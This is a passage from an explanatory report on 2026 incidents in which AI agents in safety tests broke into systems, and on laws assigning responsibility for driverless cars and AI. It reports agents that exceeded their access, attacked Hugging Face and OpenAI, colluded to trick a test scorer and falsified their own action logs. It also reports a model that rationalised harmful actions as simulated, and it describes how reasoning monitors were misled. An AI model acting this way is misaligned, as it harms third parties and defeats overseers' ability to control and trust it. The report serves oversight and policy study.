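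| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | Staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert after agents overloaded a shared software service; staff found that they had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restricted access to it |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
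| 8 July | | Agents reached the internet again |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, found the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board. The company seems to have failed more at understanding what its alerts meant than at detecting problems. On 27 June, for example, staff had an alert and knew which test had caused it, but still let the test run.

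The alert on 19 July also came from different actions, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. Investigators then found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files connected with earlier tests. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part only from Hugging Face, which had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

OpenAI was already monitoring its models' written reasoning before the attack, but mainly where employees used the models for coding and in its most advanced training runs, and it says it did not monitor every run. After the attack, it began extending the monitors to all work in which a model uses tools. The most serious alerts now reach staff at any hour, and the company is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

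OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what the attack looked like, and detecting a new attack is harder. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had stopped the agents. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would have helped on 27 June, when staff had already confirmed that the alert was real.

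At Anthropic, too, automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks that could reward a model for cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left the tasks in use.

### The independent investigation

OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days, without pay. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

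The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part. A monitor that examined the agents separately might have seen only a small contribution from each, such as a request for information or a report on a failed attempt. The scale became clear only when someone read the agents' messages together.

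The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The investigators found no deliberately misleading analysis, but they could not rule it out.

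Agents had also falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small tests. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive, although the two reports may concern different logs. Either way, a monitor needs a second source of evidence, such as network records stored where the agent cannot change them.

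The investigators report little about why monitoring failed, because OpenAI set the scope of their investigation. They looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the earlier warnings, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The scope also excluded how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI investigated the attack and what it planned to change. OpenAI could also redact confidential information, though Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they noted it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

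METR wants future investigations to go further and establish whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would fix it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic comes closer to that standard because it runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information.

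### Safety tests as a source of danger

Most of these breaches happened during tests meant to make AI safer. To measure how well a model can hack, developers switch off the safeguards that would normally stop it and tell it to attack a practice target. The main protection for everyone else is then the isolation of the test environment.

All four Anthropic incidents happened in tests built by the same outside firm, Irregular. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one case, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers.

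The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

Outside testing is still worthwhile, but each additional tester adds another place where a powerful model runs with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says it had overlooked tests by third parties "above all". It now asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before they begin, to state in the instructions what the model may and may not do, and to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live.

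Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. In the test behind the Hugging Face attack, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task had more reason to look for a way to cheat. Removing such tasks would probably prevent more trouble than slightly improving the monitor, though developers can't remove every impossible task from ordinary work. For example, the agent that entered the Medicare portal was only looking for figures on public medical spending, and the site had refused it access.

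### When the written reasoning misleads

The Hugging Face agents tried to falsify records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to hide their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 was a harder case because it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was publishing the malicious package. In July, Anthropic largely took these statements at face value and described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

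Anthropic later withdrew that judgement. Its researchers reran the model from points midway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still behaved in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that the company should not have relied on the model's account of what it believed.

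The company also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught this kind of behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity filters from a released model, Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters for autonomous work in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
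| New monitors that read the reasoning afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5, whose reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real |

A monitor designed to judge whether the model intends harm can be wrong if the model's account is wrong. It is safer to check something that can be verified from the records, such as whether the computer has contacted an address on the public internet. Anthropic ran these tests itself on incidents it already understood, so the results are better evidence of how the monitors differ than of how often any of them would catch something new.

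Written reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring as models change. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which could teach them to hide what they are doing. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, became harder to monitor. Under OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face attack, monitors examine tool use and sequences of actions as well as reasoning, and separate controls restrict network access and raise an alarm if an agent tries to get round them.

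### Interventions that nobody hears about

Companies have strong reasons to disclose a break-in, since the victim may disclose it first, but little reason to announce that a monitor stopped an agent before anything happened. The public record therefore makes monitoring look worse than it is, just as accident reports leave out the crashes that safety drivers prevent.

A few successes are publicly known. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed signs that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its malicious package, automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 computers had run it, but the removal limited the damage.

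The record also leaves out breaches that nobody has found. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring about incidents like the known ones, but less so about a kind that neither the software nor Claude would recognise.

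Nobody outside these companies can calculate how often monitoring works, because that requires knowing how many dangerous actions agents attempted, including those the monitors missed. Developers could estimate the rate with tests similar to the repeat checks in Gujarat. They would insert known examples of misbehaviour into ordinary work without telling the reviewers, then publish how many the monitors flagged, how many the staff acted on and how long the staff took. OpenAI says it is adding automated tests of whether its controls work. A safety case for a training run would be easier to judge if it included the results of such tests.

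## Who is answerable by law when no person supervises?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to test their monitors in this way and publish the results. Makers of driverless vehicles have less freedom in a growing number of countries, because legislators there have begun to specify who is legally responsible for a vehicle that nobody is driving. These laws differ in who is responsible, whom they answer to and what penalties they face.

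### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards voted for the first global rules on automated driving. They cover fully driverless vehicles and "Level 3" cars, in which a person may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals. The manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

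The rules contain few tests that a vehicle simply passes or fails. Japan's representative told the forum in March that they rely more on the safety case, monitoring in use and the manufacturer's safety management system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces parts of the session reports. A safety management system is a company's own set of procedures for finding, reducing and tracking risks throughout a product's life. The law firm guide Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes who checks what under the draft rules:

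| Requirement | What the manufacturer must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain | The regulator, which can ask for demonstrations or more tests |
| Safety management system | Manage risk from development until after deployment | Independent auditors inside and outside the company |
| Credible testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show how far the simulations can be trusted | The regulator, which judges whether the tests suit the claims |
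| In-service monitoring and reporting | Investigate safety problems and report them | The regulator, which receives the reports |

Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain, whereas the American reporting order covers only crashes. If a car not designed for flooded roads drove onto one, the manufacturer would have to report this even if the car hit nothing. Someone must also be able to disable the driving system remotely, and it must stay off until it is reauthorised.

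In the European Union, Japan and South Korea, an official authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, though the authority need not do all the work itself. Under the EU's earlier rules for driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), approval authorities or the testing organisations they designate ("technical services") assess whether a system meets the requirements.

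Once one country has approved a vehicle under the UN regulation, the manufacturer can sell it in the other participating countries without further approval. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive the vehicle, and Britain's representative answered that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. Passengers in many countries may therefore depend on one authority's work. If manufacturers can choose where to apply, they have some of the same freedom as the polluting plants in Gujarat that chose their own auditors.

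The standard of a competent and careful driver is not numerical. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal for the official guidance would have manufacturers explain how they define and apply it. Suppose one manufacturer decides that a careful driver has 1 injury crash per million miles and another decides on 2. Both could meet their own standard, even though the second fleet has injury crashes twice as often. The authority can reject a poor definition only if its staff know enough to challenge the manufacturer.

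British officials have already found requirements in the UN regulation with no provision for assessing them, as well as assessments that correspond to no requirement. They also considered what would happen if authorities approved driving systems separately from vehicles, so that a software company could supply several carmakers without repeating the whole assessment. One of the problems they listed was unclear legal responsibility. If a taxi brakes too late, for example, the software company might blame the brakes while the carmaker blames the software.

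Guidance on applying the rules was still a draft in September 2026, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027. A working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. The European Commission has already suggested that manufacturers prepare an emergency plan for fleet-wide failures.

### When the UN rules take effect

The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement that provides for countries to recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China.

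Regulation 185 will be adopted and enter into force about 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* gives the number of parties as 62, so 13 objections would block it. That is unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June and all of those supported the regulation. A country that objects would not have to apply the regulation even if it is adopted.

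UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the July notice shows this is wrong for Regulation 185. Sandhu and colleagues give a similar period for the Global Technical Regulation, counted from its formal notification. However, that regulation doesn't bind manufacturers in a country until the country writes it into its own law, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't.

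### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearer about who answers for a vehicle's driving. A vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" before anyone can use it autonomously on the road. Its own equipment must be able to control it without anyone monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, and it must drive safely and legally. The first requirement closely matches the narrower definition of a system without human oversight.

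Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company has to have a good reputation and enough money, and it must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. For vehicles that can complete a whole journey without a responsible user on board, the government can also license operators to deal with problems such as breakdowns. An account of the act on the legal news site Mondaq describes several parties with different duties:

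| Who answers | For what | To whom | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authorised company | How the vehicle drives, and information about its safety | The transport secretary and the courts | A fine, loss of the authorisation or prosecution |
| The licensed operator | Overseeing journeys that have no user in charge | The transport secretary and the courts | Loss of the licence or prosecution |
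| A person the company or operator nominates | Whether the safety information is accurate | The courts | Prosecution |
| The user in charge | Taking over when asked, and matters other than driving | The police and the courts | Prosecution for the usual offences |
| The insurer | Compensation | The injured person | The insurer pays, then can recover the money from whoever was responsible |

While an authorised driving feature is on, the user is not responsible for how the vehicle drives. This immunity doesn't cover tampering with the system, and it ends if the time allowed to respond to the vehicle's takeover request runs out.

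Since 2021, the law has required the insurer to pay first, so an injured person does not have to prove whose software or sensor failed. But the insurer can pay without explaining anything. If compensation were the only consequence, a company could treat crashes as a cost of doing business.

The transport secretary can demand information and interviews from the company. It is an offence to give false or misleading safety information, or to destroy or suppress information to prevent an accurate account. These offences are more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. The person the company nominates can be guilty of an equivalent offence, but both have a defence if they took proper care. If a company left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its reports, as Cruise did, an individual could be prosecuted as well as the company. The threat of prosecution will work best if companies nominate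 someone senior enough to see all the data and overrule colleagues who want to withhold some of it.

The act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents independently to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. Aviation similarly separates investigation from blame, because people may speak more openly to an investigator who is not trying to punish them. The transport secretary must assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet every year.

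In June 2026 the government published ten draft safety principles, which would guide the self-driving test and the annual assessment. The consultation closed on 9 September. National Law Review reports that under the principles, vehicles should respond safely to instructions from emergency services, recognise the limits of their abilities, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The last of these could count against a taxi fleet that had few crashes overall if most of the people it injured were children.

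Under the draft, companies that compare their vehicles with human drivers would also have to use data from comparable places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The EU's 2022 rules define an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, without excluding bad drivers from the comparison. In a hypothetical district where all human drivers average 3 injury crashes per million miles and the careful ones average 1.5, a fleet with 2 would meet the European standard but not the British one.

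Waymo's published comparisons are with all human drivers, not just careful ones, so they would not meet the draft British standard as they stand. Because nobody knows how many miles careful people drive, the government will probably have to accept an estimate or pay for better data.

Many parts of the act were not yet in force in early 2026, and the government still had to write much of the detailed law and guidance. Another account on Mondaq describes the act as providing assurance throughout a vehicle's life, with powers to monitor data and enforce compliance after authorisation. But nobody can yet say how strictly officials will use those powers, or whether they will have enough engineers to check what companies tell them.

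### American and Chinese rules

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so no official approves a vehicle before sale. No federal standard covers automated driving systems. A developer can write a safety case, as Aurora and Waymo have, but no federal rule requires a regulator to approve it before the vehicles go into service.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade body for carmakers, supported the UN vote but warned against copying the rules into American law. Federal standards must be objective and measurable so that a manufacturer can tell whether its vehicles comply. The alliance argues that "competent and careful" is too vague to be such a standard, and that a rule against ever causing a collision is impossible to meet. It also objects to regulating a company's internal processes, because the result depends on the judgement of the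 people involved and "third-party review does not resolve this subjectivity".

The alliance represents the companies that would face these reviews, but its argument is partly right. Two competent reviewers can reach different judgments about a safety case, whereas a stopping distance can be measured. The alliance wants regulators to develop measurable tests based on traffic scenarios instead. Such tests would be useful for known dangers, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, but they can't cover situations nobody has thought to include. A regulator could require both the tests and a reviewed safety case.

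For now, NHTSA relies mostly on crash reports, investigations, recalls and fines once a vehicle is on the road. On 31 July 2026 it began gathering comments for new guidance, which may have chapters on safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

California has more direct control because driverless fleets need permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles. The department used this power to suspend Cruise and to take Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways. Each company immediately lost part of its business, without a court first having to decide on a fine. A state law that took effect in July 2026 also lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Before that, officers had trouble ticketing a car with no driver.

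In February 2026 a member of the House introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework, according to Sidley. A single set of rules would be easier to follow for companies that operate in many states. But if the law took away California's power over permits without giving NHTSA a similar way to stop a fleet quickly, driverless companies would be less accountable than they are now.

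China has chosen more detailed requirements. Its representative told the UN forum that the national rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published the mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If a driverless vehicle has to end its trip early, it must switch on its hazard lights and stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how serious the failure is. An inspector can check this on a test track, but vehicles face harder choices on real streets, as in the flooded car park in Atlanta.

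### When blame falls on the nearest person

In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the fatal crash in Tempe. The following year, prosecutors charged the car's operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She deserved some of the blame, but none of the managers and engineers whose decisions had left the car dependent on her faced charges.

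The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This is unfair to the worker and bad for safety, since a company that can satisfy the courts by letting one employee take the blame has less reason to fix the design.

Britain's immunity for users gives the clearest protection when the driver's seat is empty. Level 3 cars are a harder case because responsibility passes back to a person during the trip. The British act requires a warning that the user can perceive and enough time to prepare to take over. The car must drive safely during that time, signal again when it ends, and cope if the user still does not respond.

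Even so, the user can be responsible for what happens once the time allowed for taking over is up. Someone who has been watching a film may be able to grab the wheel in a few seconds and still not know that a motorcycle is alongside. Whether the immunity is fair will depend on how much time regulators require, and on evidence that ordinary people can take over safely within it.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group pointed out in September 2026 that the UN rules do not clearly define when a handover initiated by the car begins. They propose that an early notice to get ready should not count as the beginning. They also want the car to keep control until the handover is complete, switch off any film it is showing, and bring itself to a safe stop if the person is not ready in time. These changes would make it harder for a manufacturer to blame a user who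 never really had control.

Remote staff could also become convenient to blame. Under the EU's 2022 rules, a remote worker may suggest a route or confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, but must not drive. The vehicle's own system remains in charge of driving, which makes it easier to hold the manufacturer responsible when the system follows bad advice. In the Austin school bus case, for example, an investigator could ask why one agent's wrong answer was enough to make a car pass a bus with flashing red lights.

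### Laws for other AI systems

These vehicle laws don't cover an AI agent that works on a computer. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is broader, but it relies on human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

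The EU AI Act requires monitoring as well as human oversight. Providers must collect data on how their systems perform in use and report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. An authority can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most high-risk uses, providers check their own compliance before release, with no outside audit.

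Article 14 has the weakness that Green found in other policies, because a company could name a trained reviewer who has only 20 seconds for each decision. An authority could reasonably object that this is not effective oversight, but it would need data on how often the reviewer catches mistakes. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

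The United States has no comparable federal law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count if this shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Developers might therefore not have to report agents that broke into a company's computers without hurting anyone.

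California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The European maximum of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for the same company. A company that expects to gain more than $1 million by releasing a model a week earlier might decide to risk the Californian fine, so publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

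Illinois goes further on outside checks by requiring large developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit can examine how a company makes decisions, but developers may release several models between audits. If Illinois lets companies choose and pay their auditors, the experience in Gujarat gives reason to expect some lenient reports.

California's AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report misconduct. Another Californian bill, SB 813, would have the state approve private organisations to verify that AI is safe. An early version also gave developers some protection against injury claims if they had such an organisation's approval. That protection would encourage companies to seek an audit, but a lenient auditor could then do more harm than in Gujarat, because a false certificate might prevent an injured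 person from getting compensation.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal penalty. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that breaks it might be embarrassed, but only if the auditor or an employee makes the failure public.

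| Measure | Who must answer | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and the organisations that use their systems | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | The largest frontier developers | State officials | $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Mainly their own boards and auditors | None in law |

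### When blame falls on nobody

The opposite worry is that a system does something nobody intended, so no person seems to be at fault. The attack on Hugging Face comes close to this. Laws against hacking generally apply to someone who knowingly or intentionally enters a computer without permission. The agents are not people a court can punish, and no one at OpenAI appears to have told them to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor would struggle to apply a law written for human hackers to this case.

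A civil claim depends less on intention. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was careless, for example because its staff let a test continue after an alert on 27 June that they knew was real. A jury could find a company negligent without deciding which employee made the worst mistake or what the agents understood.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The EU is extending its product liability rules to software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under those rules, an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not use the rules.

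Neither law makes a developer pay for all the harm its system causes. Under AB 316, the injured party still has to prove the rest of the claim, such as that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Much of the evidence will be in test logs, alerts and staff messages that only the developer holds. Under the European rules, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses.
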